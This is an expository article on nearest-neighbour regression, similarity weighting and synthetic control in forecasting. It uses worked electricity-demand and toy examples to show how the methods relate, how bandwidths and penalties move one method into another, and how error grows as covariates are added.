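# Nearest-neighbour regression and similarity weighting in forecasting: what happens as covariates are added

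## Forecasting from similar past cases

Nearest-neighbour regression and similarity weighting are statistical methods that predict the outcome of a new case from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. An electricity company that wants to forecast next month's demand, for example, can find earlier months when demand and temperature were close to their current levels, and average the demand in the month after each. The company needs a file of past cases, a measure of similarity and a rule for how much each past case should count, but it doesn't need an equation linking demand to temperature. Power engineers, economists and weather forecasters use versions of the idea. Statisticians class it as nonparametric regression, meaning regression that assumes no formula for the relationship.

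### The weighted average

The case that the forecaster wants to predict is the target case. Covariates are the measured features by which the forecaster judges how similar two cases are: here, demand and mean temperature in the month just ended. Write x for the target case's covariates, xᵢ for those of past case i, and yᵢ for the outcome that followed case i. The forecast is

ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ

where the sum runs over all past cases and each weight wᵢ(x) depends on the covariates. A past case whose outcome enters the sum is a donor, and the set from which the forecaster may draw donors is the donor pool.

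The average estimates the regression function m(x), the mean outcome over all cases with covariates exactly equal to x. If the file held many such cases, their plain average would be enough. With continuous covariates it normally holds none, so the forecaster uses cases near x. Györfi (2013), in *Nonparametric Statistics*, calls this local averaging, with weights that are usually non-negative, and small for cases far from x. Dudek and Pełka (2020), in *Pattern Similarity-based Machine Learning Methods for Mid-term Load Forecasting*, write four models of monthly electricity demand in this form, changing only the weights.

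When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the forecast always falls within the range of the past cases' outcomes. This is a problem for a series with a trend, because next month's demand may be higher than any past month's. Dudek and Pełka avoid this by forecasting shapes instead of levels. They subtract the mean from each stretch of months and divide by its spread, average the shapes that followed similar shapes, and then rescale the result using a current level and spread.

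All of this assumes that cases with similar covariates have similar outcomes, which a forecaster can check. In *Similarity-based Approaches to Short-term Load Forecasting*, Dudek did so on hourly loads of the Polish power system from 2002 to 2006, correlating the distance between two days' load curves with the distance between the curves of the days that followed. The assumption held, but how well depended heavily on how Dudek described the days and which ones counted as candidates. The correlation was 0.67 for curves rescaled to a common mean and spread, but only 0.24 for loads expressed as ratios to the same hour of the previous day. For the rescaled curves, it fell to 0.34 among each day's five nearest neighbours, which are the cases a forecast would use, and rose to 0.62 when Dudek allowed only neighbours from the same day of the week.

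### Distance and units

The usual measure of similarity is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two cases' covariate values. The result depends on the covariates' units. Turcotte (2025), in *Scaling*, illustrates this with three houses. House a, whose price the forecaster wants to predict, has 4 rooms and 1,500 square feet. House b has 8 rooms, 1,520 square feet and a price of 520,000. House c has 4 rooms, 1,300 square feet and a price of 390,000.

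Measured in rooms and square feet, house b is about 20 units from a, and c is 200 units away. House b is therefore the nearest, although it has twice as many rooms as a. If floor area is recorded in thousands of square feet instead, the distances become 4.0 for b and 0.2 for c, which makes c the nearest. This change of unit alone lowers a forecast that copies the nearest neighbour's price from 520,000 to 390,000.

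The standard remedy is to standardise each covariate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that distances no longer depend on the units. With these three houses, c is then nearest, at a distance of 2.01 against 2.13 for b. Standardising treats one standard deviation of rooms as equal to one standard deviation of floor area, although a house's price may well be more sensitive to one than to the other. The standard deviations also depend on which cases are in the file, so adding a few unusual houses can change which house is nearest.

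### Three ways to set the weights

A made-up version of the electricity problem shows how the weights can differ. The donor pool has three past months, A, B and C. The covariates are demand and temperature, measured in standard deviations above or below the target month's values. The outcome is demand in the following month.

| | Demand | Temperature | Distance from target | Outcome (GWh) | Weight: two nearest neighbours | Weight: similarity weighting | Weight: synthetic control |
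|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month A | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.57 | 520 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Month B | +1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 560 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Month C | −1.2 | −0.2 | 1.22 | 440 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Forecast | | | | | 540 | 522 | 504 |

Nearest-neighbour regression takes the K past cases closest to the target case and forecasts their plain average. Each of them has weight 1/K, and every other case has weight zero. With K = 2 the donors are A and B, and the forecast is 540 GWh; with K = 1 it would be 520. The number of donors is fixed, but their distance from the target varies from case to case. As the target's covariates change, the forecast stays constant until one donor replaces another, and then it jumps.

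In similarity weighting, each case's weight falls gradually with distance. In the common Gaussian version, the weight is proportional to exp(−dᵢ²/2h²), where dᵢ is the distance of case i from the target case and h is the bandwidth, which sets how fast the weights fall. The forecaster divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one. At h = 0.5, month A gets about three quarters of the weight and the forecast is 522 GWh. At h = 0.25, month A would get more than 99 per cent, and at h = 2, the three months would count almost equally. The forecaster can also give each covariate its own bandwidth, so that some covariates matter more than others. Dudek and Pełka write their model this way, with up to 24 past months as covariates. In practice, they fix the ratios between the bandwidths by a rule of thumb and search only for a common multiplier, because searching over all the bandwidths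 at once is much harder.

Synthetic control also uses non-negative weights that sum to one, but the forecaster chooses them jointly, so that the weighted averages of the donors' covariates match the target's values. In the textbook chapter *Synthetic Control*, the weights minimise Σ vₘ(xₘ − Σ wⱼxⱼₘ)², where m runs over the covariates, j runs over the donors and vₘ is the importance of covariate m. In the electricity example, weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 match both covariates exactly, and the forecast is 504 GWh. Month C is the farthest from the target but gets twice the weight of month A, the nearest, because month C's low demand offsets month B's high demand. Economists mostly use the method to estimate what would have happened to a region without some policy. Klößner and Pfeifer (2016), in *Outside the Box*, point out that such an estimate is already a forecast, and apply the method to US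 economic growth, using time-shifted copies of the same series as donors. Their best-performing version had 36 shifted copies available and, on average, gave weight to only five.

The three forecasts differ by up to 36 GWh on the same data. The synthetic control happens to be right here because the outcomes in the table follow a linear rule: 504 GWh, plus 56 for each unit of demand, minus 16 for each unit of temperature. The errors from B and C therefore cancel. If demand responded to temperature along a curve, as it does where people both heat and cool their homes, there would be no reason to expect the errors to cancel, and relying on the closest month might be more accurate.

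### Bias, variance and how many cases to use

Each recorded outcome is the regression function's value plus noise, which is everything the covariates leave out. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts. The first is the variance of the noise in the target case, which no choice of weights can remove. The second is the variance of the forecast, or how much it would vary across different random sets of past cases. The third is the square of the bias, which is the difference between the forecast's average over all such sets and the true m(x).

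In nearest-neighbour regression, the choice of K, the number of neighbours, involves a trade-off between bias and variance. If the noise in each outcome is independent with variance σ², the noise in an average of K outcomes has variance σ²/K, so using more neighbours makes the forecast steadier. But if m changes by at most C per unit of distance, the bias is at most C times the neighbours' average distance from the target case, and this limit grows with K because each added neighbour lies farther away. Gao, Hou and Lin (2026), in *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling*, treat the distance to the Kth neighbour as the basic quantity in all such methods, because the forecast averages over cases unlike the target when this distance is too large and rests on too few cases when it is too small.

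Györfi gives a worked example with 200 simulated points and one covariate. The mean squared difference between the estimate and the true regression function was 0.0117 at K = 3, 0.0042 at K = 12 and 0.0099 at K = 50. Similarity weighting on the same data also did best at the middle setting, with differences of 0.0316, 0.0036 and 0.0126 at bandwidths of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.5. The shape of the weight curve mattered much less than the bandwidth. At a bandwidth of 0.1, weighting all cases within range equally and ignoring the rest gave 0.0041, compared with 0.0036 for weights that taper off.

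Györfi could compute these gaps because the true function was known, but a forecaster with real data doesn't know it. Nor can the forecaster rely on the fit to past cases, since K = 1 reproduces every past outcome perfectly by using each case as its own nearest neighbour. In cross-validation, the forecaster instead sets some past cases aside, forecasts them from the remaining ones, records the errors, repeats this with other cases set aside, and keeps the K or bandwidth with the smallest average error. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, proved for classification, where the outcome is a category, that a single set of held-out cases can be used to choose either K or a kernel's bandwidth. Dudek and Pełka used cross-validation to search K from 1 to 50 separately for each of 35 European countries. With time series, ordinary cross-validation may forecast a month using donors from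 later years. Rolling-origin validation prevents this by making each trial forecast only from data before its own date.

### Origins

The nearest-neighbour idea entered statistics through classification. Fix and Hodges (1951), in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, asked how to decide which of two populations an observation comes from when the form of both distributions is unknown. They first proposed counting the sample points from each population inside a small region around the observation. The size of the region was hard to choose, because a small region holds too few points for the proportions to be reliable, while a large one includes points too far away to reflect conditions at the observation. So they suggested fixing a number k in advance and widening the region until it held k points. They proved that error rates approach the best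 possible ones if k grows without limit while becoming an ever smaller share of the sample.

In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson separately proposed similarity weighting for regression, which textbooks call the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. *The Uniform Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimators* (Devroye, 1978) traces it to an earlier technique for estimating probability densities. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited data, copying the category of the single nearest neighbour errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule. Charles Stone's 1977 theorem covers weighted averages in general. Its main conditions are that, as data accumulate, the weight on distant cases vanishes and no single case keeps a noticeable share of the total. Stone proved that nearest-neighbour regression is universally consistent, meaning that its error in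 estimating m(x) shrinks to zero whatever the distribution of the data, so long as outcomes have finite variance. *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression* (Spiegelman and Sacks, 1980) extended the result to similarity weighting.

Synthetic control came much later, from economics. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the economy of the Basque Country. The method was motivated partly by dissatisfaction with donors chosen by hand. David Card's well-known 1990 study of Cuban immigration to Miami, for example, compared the city with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St. Petersburg, and justified the choice in a footnote. *Synthetic Control* calls that choice ad hoc in retrospect and notes that other cities might have given different results, although a later study using synthetic control reached similar conclusions.

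This history leaves three questions to answer from the evidence. The first is how closely the methods are related. They share a formula, but they gave three different forecasts from three months of data, and it matters whether one can turn into another at some setting of K or h. The second is what happens as the forecaster adds covariates. More covariates should allow a finer judgement of similarity, but they also make close matches rarer, and Stone's theorem does not specify how much data is enough. The third is whether to choose the number of past cases, and the cases themselves, by searching over past forecast errors or by the judgement of a person who knows the subject.

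## When a weighted average becomes nearest-neighbour regression

Similarity weighting becomes nearest-neighbour regression with K = 1 as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, because the nearest past case then gets all the weight. An average of two or more neighbours is a different limit. Synthetic control has no bandwidth, so it becomes nearest-neighbour regression only if the forecaster adds a term to the formula that sets its weights.

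### Shrinking and widening the bandwidth

Number the past cases from nearest to farthest, so that d₁ is the distance from the target case to the nearest one. The Gaussian weight of case i is exp(−dᵢ²/2h²) divided by the total over all cases. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the nearest case's term leaves its value unchanged and gives

wᵢ = exp(−(dᵢ² − d₁²)/2h²) / Σⱼ exp(−(dⱼ² − d₁²)/2h²)

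For the nearest case, the top of the fraction is exp(0) = 1 at every bandwidth. For any case farther away, dᵢ² − d₁² is positive, so as h falls towards zero, the exponent goes to minus infinity and the weight goes to zero. If two cases tie for nearest, they share the weight equally. As h grows, the exponents go to zero and each of the n cases gets weight 1/n. The forecast is the plain mean of the outcomes in the file, whatever the target case looks like.

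Suppose that three past cases lie at distances 1, 1.5 and 3 from the target and had outcomes of 10, 20 and 40.

| Rule | Weight at distance 1 | Weight at distance 1.5 | Weight at distance 3 | Forecast | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, h = 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian, h = 1 | 0.644 | 0.345 | 0.012 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| Gaussian, h = 10 | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.325 | 23.1 | 3.0 |
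| Inverse distance, a = 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 18.3 | 2.6 |
| Inverse distance, a = 2 | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Inverse distance, a = 10 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, K = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, K = 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, K = 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 23.3 | 3.0 |

At h = 0.3, the case at distance 1.5 gets about a thousandth of the weight, although it is only 1.5 times as far away as the nearest. At h = 10, the forecast is within about 0.2 of the plain mean. The Gaussian weights never reach either limit, because every case has some positive weight at any finite bandwidth. The rearranged formula is also safer to program. At h = 0.02, the original formula requires exp(−1250) for the nearest case, which a computer rounds to zero, so the weights become zero divided by zero.

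The last column of the table gives the effective number of cases, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It measures how much noise the averaging removes. Curth, Poon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses* that if the noise in each outcome is independent with variance σ², the noise in a weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ². When K cases share the weight equally, this variance is σ²/K and the effective number is K. The forecast at h = 1 is therefore about as noisy as a plain average of 1.9 cases.

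The effective number lets a forecaster compare a bandwidth with a K, at least for noise. It doesn't measure bias, since two sets of weights with the same effective number can rely on cases at quite different distances. It also overstates how much averaging reduces noise when the noise in the donors' outcomes is positively correlated, as it may well be for neighbouring months.

When the effective number of cases is one, the forecast carries the full noise of a single outcome, even as more data brings the nearest case closer to the target. *Deep learning* (2021) gives this as the reason the one-neighbour rule is not consistent when outcomes are noisy. Letting K, the number of neighbours, grow with the size of the dataset can fix this.

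### Exponents and temperatures

Other weight formulas have the same two limits. In inverse-distance weighting, the weight is proportional to d⁻ᵃ, and raising the exponent a has a similar effect to reducing the bandwidth. Relative to the nearest case, case i has weight (d₁/dᵢ)ᵃ. When a = 0, all cases have equal weight. As a grows, the relative weight goes to zero for every case except the nearest. Only the ratios between distances matter, so doubling all the distances leaves the relative weights unchanged, whereas with Gaussian weights it has the same effect as halving the bandwidth.

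Forecasters have often fixed the exponent a in advance, but *Improved Forecasting for Multivariate Time Series using GNAR models* (Liu, Nason and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from data. The model covers a network of related time series, such as measurements at connected sites. It forecasts each series from its own recent values and a weighted average of its neighbours' recent values, so the donors are other series instead of earlier cases. Earlier versions normally used equal weights (a = 0) or reciprocal distances (a = 1). Liu and colleagues choose a together with the model's other coefficients by minimising the squared forecast errors. They prove that the estimate converges to the true exponent as the series get longer, and report better forecasts of ground displacement at Brumadinho in Brazil.

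Estimating the exponent makes fitting harder, since the squared error may have several local minima. Liu and colleagues prove that the exponent's effect on the weights vanishes as the exponent goes to infinity, which is the nearest-neighbour limit. In the three-case example, raising a from 10 to 20 moves the forecast only from 10.17 to 10.00. Past forecast errors can therefore show that the exponent is large, but hardly how large. This imprecision matters little for the forecast, but it means that the estimated value deserves little interpretation.

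Attention layers in neural networks use the same formula. An attention layer compares one item, the query, with a set of others, the keys. Each key gets a similarity score s, and the layer averages the values attached to the keys with weights proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) gives both limits. As T falls to zero, the highest-scoring key gets all the weight, and as T grows without limit, the weights become equal.

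Attention is exactly Gaussian similarity weighting when the query and the keys are vectors of length 1 and the score is their dot product, meaning the sum of the products of their coordinates. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2s, so

exp(−d²/2h²) = exp(−1/h²) · exp(s/h²)

The factor exp(−1/h²) is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are normalised to sum to one. This leaves an attention weight with T = h², so the bandwidth is the square root of the temperature, as *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) notes. The correspondence no longer holds if the keys differ in length, because a long key can score higher than a closer one.

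*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which uses distances between the raw covariates, with attention weights based on a similarity measure learned from the outcomes. Even where their formulas agree, the two methods may differ in which past case is nearest. At a low temperature, when each forecast depends on only one past case, they could therefore use different cases.

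### Averages of two or more neighbours

Similarity weighting with a very small bandwidth becomes nearest-neighbour regression with K = 1, but not with any larger K. For example, with three cases and K = 2, nearest-neighbour regression uses weights of ½, ½ and 0. No bandwidth gives these with Gaussian weights, because two cases at different distances never have equal weights at a finite bandwidth, and the third case always has some weight.

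The inverse-distance row with a = 2 has exactly the same forecast, 15, and effective number, 2, as K = 2. The match is misleading because the weights are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, and the farthest case still affects the forecast. If that case's outcome were 400 instead of 40, the forecast with a = 2 would rise from 15 to 40.7, while the forecast with K = 2 would still be 15.

The difference also appears when the case being forecast is already in the file. Its distance from itself is zero, so the similarity-weighted forecast approaches its recorded outcome as the bandwidth shrinks. Nearest-neighbour regression with K = 2 instead averages that outcome with the outcome of the closest other case. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) notes that the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule generally reproduces the recorded data only when K = 1.

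Nearest-neighbour regression with K above 1 uses a flat weight curve, giving equal weight to every case within some radius and none to cases outside it. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) treats averaging within a fixed radius as a special case of similarity weighting. If there are no ties, setting the radius to the distance of the Kth nearest case gives exactly K neighbours. In the example, any radius from 1.5 up to, but not including, 3 gives K = 2. The radius needed for a given K varies with the target, because the second-nearest case may be 1.5 units from one target and 6 from another.

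The main practical difference between choosing K and choosing a bandwidth is that a fixed K averages the same number of cases for every target, whereas with a fixed bandwidth the effective number varies. If the three cases in the example were each 4 units farther away, at distances of 5, 5.5 and 7, the effective number at h = 1 would fall from 1.9 to 1.1. A bandwidth that averages sensibly where the data are dense may thus amount to copying one case where they are sparse. With a flat curve of fixed radius, or a Gaussian curve cut off at three bandwidths, there may be no donors at all. At h = 0.3, the Gaussian cut-off is 0.9, and even the nearest case in the original example, at a distance of 1, is too far away. For such curves, shrinking the bandwidth to zero leaves no forecast unless some past case matches the target exactly.

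Gaussian weights can still lead to nearest-neighbour regression for any K. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* describes weight curves restricted to the K nearest cases. If the forecaster keeps only those K cases and then widens the bandwidth, each weight approaches 1/K and the forecast approaches the cases' simple average. With the two nearest cases in the example, the forecast is 13.5 at h = 1 and 15.0 at h = 10.

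A rule that fits past cases perfectly does not necessarily rely on one neighbour. *Fit without fear* (2021) describes an average over the K nearest cases with weights proportional to d⁻ᵃ, where d is the distance to each case. The weight grows without limit as the distance goes to zero, so the rule reproduces every recorded outcome, just as K = 1 does. Away from the recorded cases it averages over several neighbours, and with a suitable exponent it is consistent.

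### Capping the weights or charging for uneven ones

Both methods can also be written as minimisation problems, which makes them easier to compare with synthetic control. Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, show that nearest-neighbour regression solves the following problem:

minimise Σ wᵢdᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/K and Σ wᵢ = 1

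The sum is the donors' average distance from the target. Without the cap of 1/K, minimising it would put all the weight on the nearest case. With the cap, the nearest case can take only 1/K, so the weight is split equally among the K nearest cases. For K = 2 in the example, the average distance is 1.25, and no other weights of at most one half can lower it.

Gaussian weights come from a softer version of the same idea. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) proves that attention weights minimise an average cost plus a charge for departing from equal weights, with the temperature setting the size of the charge. If the cost is the squared distance, the Gaussian weights minimise

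Σ wᵢdᵢ² + 2h² Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ)

The second sum is zero when all n weights are equal and rises to log n when one case has all the weight. As h goes to zero, the penalty disappears and the nearest case gets all the weight. As h grows, the penalty outweighs the distances and the weights approach equality. The cap and the penalty both make the forecast average over more than one case, but the cap excludes all but K cases, whereas the penalty leaves every case with some weight.

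In both problems, each donor's contribution to the total distance depends only on its own position, so two donors on the same side of the target add as much to the total as two at the same distances on opposite sides.

### The joint fit in synthetic control

With synthetic control, it matters a great deal which side the donors are on. Leaving aside the importance weights on the covariates, the method minimises

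‖x − Σ wᵢxᵢ‖²

where the double bars denote Euclidean distance. This is the squared distance between the target and the donors' average, whereas nearest-neighbour regression minimises the average of the donors' distances. Two donors 10 units away on opposite sides of the target give a perfect score, because their midpoint is the target itself. Meteorologists use a similar joint fit when they build what they call constructed analogues from several past weather patterns.

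The possible weighted averages of the donors fill a region called the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the donors. *Synthetic Control*, a 2026 article by Alberto Abadie and Yucheng Shang, describes the solution as the point in this region closest to the target. If the target lies outside the region, that point is on a side facing the target, so a donor that belongs only to sides facing away gets no weight. This holds for any positive importance weights. When the target is outside, the number of donors with positive weight is also no larger than the number of covariates, unless the donors line up in a special way.

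These restrictions can be severe. In Abadie and Shang's reanalysis of a Californian tobacco control programme, the donors' convex hull had 26,282 faces (sides, edges and corners), but only 226 could contain the solution under some choice of positive importance weights for each covariate. In nearest-neighbour regression, the forecaster sets the number of donors directly, and the geometry determines only which donors are chosen.

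### A penalty that leads back to the nearest neighbour

Abadie and L’Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, connect synthetic control to nearest-neighbour regression by adding the donors' average squared distance to the problem:

minimise ‖x − Σ wᵢxᵢ‖² + λ Σ wᵢ‖x − xᵢ‖²

The weights are again non-negative and sum to one. The penalty λ sets how much each donor's own distance counts relative to the joint fit. The solution approaches synthetic control as λ goes to zero, while all the weight goes to the nearest donor as λ goes to infinity, because only the average squared distance then matters.

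Take one covariate, with donors at 0 and 1 and the target at 0.4. If w is the weight on the donor at 1, the donors' average is also w, and the problem is to minimise

(0.4 − w)² + λ[0.16(1 − w) + 0.36w]

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 0.4 − 0.1λ. Synthetic control gives w = 0.4, which matches the target exactly. The weight falls as λ rises, reaches zero at λ = 4 and stays there because weights can't be negative. From λ = 4 onwards, the method is nearest-neighbour regression with K = 1.

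So the penalised method reaches the nearest neighbour at a finite setting, unlike Gaussian weighting, which only approaches it. This is true in general if one donor is strictly nearest. Suppose that donor, x₁, has all the weight and the forecaster moves a small share ε to donor j. The joint fit improves by about 2ε(x − x₁)·(xⱼ − x₁), where the dot again denotes the sum of the coordinates' products, while the penalty rises by ελ(dⱼ² − d₁²). The move is not worthwhile if

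λ ≥ 2(x − x₁)·(xⱼ − x₁) / (dⱼ² − d₁²)

When this holds for every other donor, the nearest one gets all the weight. In the monthly electricity demand example, with months A, B and C as donors, the threshold is about 1.52. Month A shares the weight with at least one other month until the threshold is passed, after which it has all the weight and the forecast is 520 GWh, up from synthetic control's 504 GWh.

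The threshold depends on the target, so the same λ can have different effects on different targets. With donors at 0 and 1 and a target at 0.1, the nearest donor gets all the weight once λ reaches 0.25. If the target is at 0.5, the donors are equally close and their weights stay equal at any λ. In general, no value of λ gives the ordinary average of two or more neighbours. To get that average as a limit, the forecaster would also have to cap each weight at 1/K, as in Kellogg and colleagues' version of nearest-neighbour regression.

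Abadie and L'Hour also added the penalty because many combinations of donors may exactly match a target inside the convex hull, and plain synthetic control gives no basis for choosing between them. With a third donor at 0.3, for instance, a target at 0.4 can be matched by weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the donors at 0 and 1, or by weights of 6/7 and 1/7 on the donors at 0.3 and 1. The average squared distance is 0.24 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second, so even a tiny penalty favours the second. *Synthetic Control Group Methods in the Presence of Interference* (Grossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2020) used the penalised method for this reason to estimate how a new light rail line had affected shops on a street in Florence, and chose λ by cross-validation on streets that the line didn't affect. The software in *Penalized Synthetic Control Estimation* (van Kesteren, 2024) tries 100 values of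 λ by default and keeps the one with the smallest squared error on held-out outcomes.

Curth and colleagues reach the same two endpoints with a different term. They subtract λ Σwᵢ² from the synthetic control objective, which rewards uneven weights and therefore a low effective number of cases. With donors at 0 and 1 and the target at 0.4, the nearest donor gets all the weight once λ reaches 0.4. Uneven weights make the forecasts noisier, but Curth and colleagues want to build a realistic comparison group of patients. Averages of several patients vary less than real patients do, so a group made of such averages would have too few early deaths and too few long survivors.

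### Extrapolation error and interpolation error

Whether a forecaster should prefer synthetic control or the nearest neighbour depends on the source of the error. With m(x) as the mean outcome at covariates x, and noise left aside, Kellogg and colleagues split the truth minus the forecast into two parts:

m(x) − Σ wᵢm(xᵢ) = [m(x) − m(Σ wᵢxᵢ)] + [m(Σ wᵢxᵢ) − Σ wᵢm(xᵢ)]

The first bracket is the extrapolation error, which arises when the donors' average covariates differ from the target's. The second is the interpolation error, which arises when the outcome at the donors' average covariates differs from the average of the donors' outcomes. Synthetic control keeps the extrapolation error small, and an exact match removes it. It has no interpolation error if m is linear. The single nearest neighbour has no interpolation error because there is nothing to average, but it has an extrapolation error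 unless its covariates equal the target's.

In the example with donors at 0 and 1 and the target at 0.4, suppose the outcome is x². The target's true outcome is then 0.16, but synthetic control forecasts 0.4 and nearest-neighbour regression forecasts 0. If the outcome is x instead, the true outcome is 0.4, which synthetic control forecasts exactly, while nearest-neighbour regression still forecasts 0.

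| | λ = 0 (synthetic control) | λ = 2.4 | λ = 4 (nearest neighbour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Outcome x²: extrapolation error | 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Outcome x²: interpolation error | −0.24 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Outcome x²: total error | −0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Outcome x: extrapolation error | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Outcome x: interpolation error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome x: total error | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

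At λ = 2.4 the two errors cancel if the outcome is x², but only by coincidence, given this curve and the target's position. The forecasts are the same under both rules because the donors' outcomes are the same, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The forecaster therefore needs outcomes from other cases to tell which rule holds and which λ is best. Kellogg and colleagues use rolling-origin validation to set each method's share in an average of the two methods' forecasts, an approach they tested on Spanish regions.

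Averaging over more neighbours brings interpolation error back. With K = 2, the forecast in this example is 0.5 and the donors' average x is also 0.5. If the outcome is x², the extrapolation error is −0.09 and the interpolation error is −0.25, so K = 2 does worse than either synthetic control or K = 1. It might still be the better choice when outcomes are noisy, because its effective number of donors is 2.

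The one general guarantee in favour of near donors is that the limit on the bias of nearest-neighbour regression also holds for the other methods. The total error is at most C times the donors' average distance from the target, where C is the most that m can change per unit of distance. Nearest-neighbour regression makes this limit as small as the cap on the weights allows. Synthetic control instead minimises C times the distance between the target and the donors' average, which limits only the extrapolation error. That distance can be zero even when the donors themselves are far from the target, as is the case here.

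But this worst-case guarantee understates how accurate synthetic control can be when the donors are close. Over a short enough stretch, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so synthetic control's interpolation error shrinks faster than the nearest neighbour's extrapolation error as the donors approach the target. Suppose the outcome is x² and the donors move to 0.36 and 0.46, a tenth of their previous distances from the target. Synthetic control's error falls from 0.24 to 0.0024, while the nearest neighbour's falls only from 0.16 to 0.03. Synthetic control was less accurate than the nearest neighbour with the distant donors, but its error is now smaller by a factor of about 13.

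The same reasoning explains the form of Abadie and L'Hour's penalty. When the match is exact and the outcome is x², the size of the interpolation error equals the donors' average squared distance. With the extra donor at 0.3, the two exact matches have errors of 0.24 and 0.06, which equal their penalties. For other smooth outcomes, the penalty is only a rough guide to the error, because curvature varies by location and between covariates.

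Che, Meng and Miratrix (2024) use both ideas in *Caliper Synthetic Matching*. They first keep only the donors within a chosen radius of the target, scaling distance by how closely each covariate needs to match. They then fit synthetic control weights among those donors, which removes the part of the error that is linear in the covariates. The method requires enough nearby donors, and the radius can widen where there are few.

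Sometimes a forecaster can instead transform the outcome so that it is linear in the covariates. Curth and colleagues consider survival times that grow exponentially with a patient's covariates. Because an exponential curve bends upwards, synthetic control with an exact match overestimates the expected survival time. The logarithm of survival time is linear in the covariates, so synthetic control has no interpolation error on that scale, but converting the forecast back to survival time introduces a new bias. If the noise in the logarithms is normal with variance σ², the true mean contains a factor exp(σ²/2), while the mean of the converted forecast contains only exp(σ²/2N), where N is the effective number of cases. With σ = 1 and N = 2, the forecast is on average 22 per cent too low. Any weighted average of logarithms has this bias, including an average of K neighbours, and the bias grows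 as N increases.

Curth and colleagues also compared the methods on data from 2,091 Dutch breast cancer patients who had received neither hormone therapy nor chemotherapy. They drew target groups with better than average prospects and used the remaining patients as donors. When close matches were available, nearest-neighbour matching and synthetic control gave essentially the same survival curves. When the researchers removed the donors closest to the target group, synthetic control could predict individual survival times more accurately, while the single nearest neighbour better reproduced the group's spread of survival times. Intermediate penalties gave results between the two on both measures.

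## What the proofs say about adding covariates

Each added covariate increases the distance between the target and its nearest past cases, and the number of cases needed to keep that distance small grows exponentially with the number of covariates. With all constants set to one, a squared error of about 0.01 requires 1,000 past cases with one covariate, 10,000 with two and a trillion with ten. Weighting the cases unequally does not solve this, and neither can any other method that assumes only that outcomes change at a limited rate. Far fewer cases are needed when the covariates move together, as they often do in practice.

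### How far away the neighbours are

Suppose that n past cases are spread evenly over a region of volume one, with one dimension for each of d covariates. A ball of radius r around the target has a volume proportional to rᵈ, so it holds about nrᵈ cases, leaving out a constant that depends on d. The Kth neighbour lies at the radius where this count reaches K:

nrᵈ ≈ K, so r ≈ (K/n)^(1/d)

With one covariate, doubling the number of cases halves the distance to the Kth neighbour. With ten covariates, doubling the number of cases shortens the distance by only 7 per cent, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many cases.

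The same calculation is easier to picture with a cube. A cube that holds 10 per cent of evenly spread data must have a volume of 0.1, so its side is 0.1^(1/d). That is 10 per cent of the axis with one covariate, 32 per cent with two and 79 per cent with ten. In ten dimensions, the "most similar" tenth of the file therefore includes cases from across most of the range of every covariate. Keeping only the most similar hundredth reduces the span to 63 per cent. (The distances also become nearly equal to one another, which is a separate problem.)

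### The best K and the error that remains

The distance formula puts a rate on the trade-off between bias and variance. The limit on the bias, C times the neighbours' distance, makes the squared bias of order C²(K/n)^(2/d), while the variance is still σ²/K. The total is near its smallest when the two are equal:

C²(K/n)^(2/d) = σ²/K, which gives K = (σ²/C²)^(d/(d+2)) · n^(2/(d+2))

With C and σ set to one, the best K is of order n^(2/(d+2)), and the squared bias and the variance are each n^(−2/(d+2)). Both equal 0.01 when n is 10^(d+2).

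| Covariates | Best K at n = 1,000 | Share of each axis the neighbours span | Squared bias and variance, each | Cases needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 0.01 | 10³ |
| 2 | 32 | 18% | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 16 | 25% | 0.06 | 10⁵ |
| 5 | 7 | 37% | 0.14 | 10⁷ |
| 10 | 3 | 56% | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 20 | 2 | 73% | 0.53 | 10²² |

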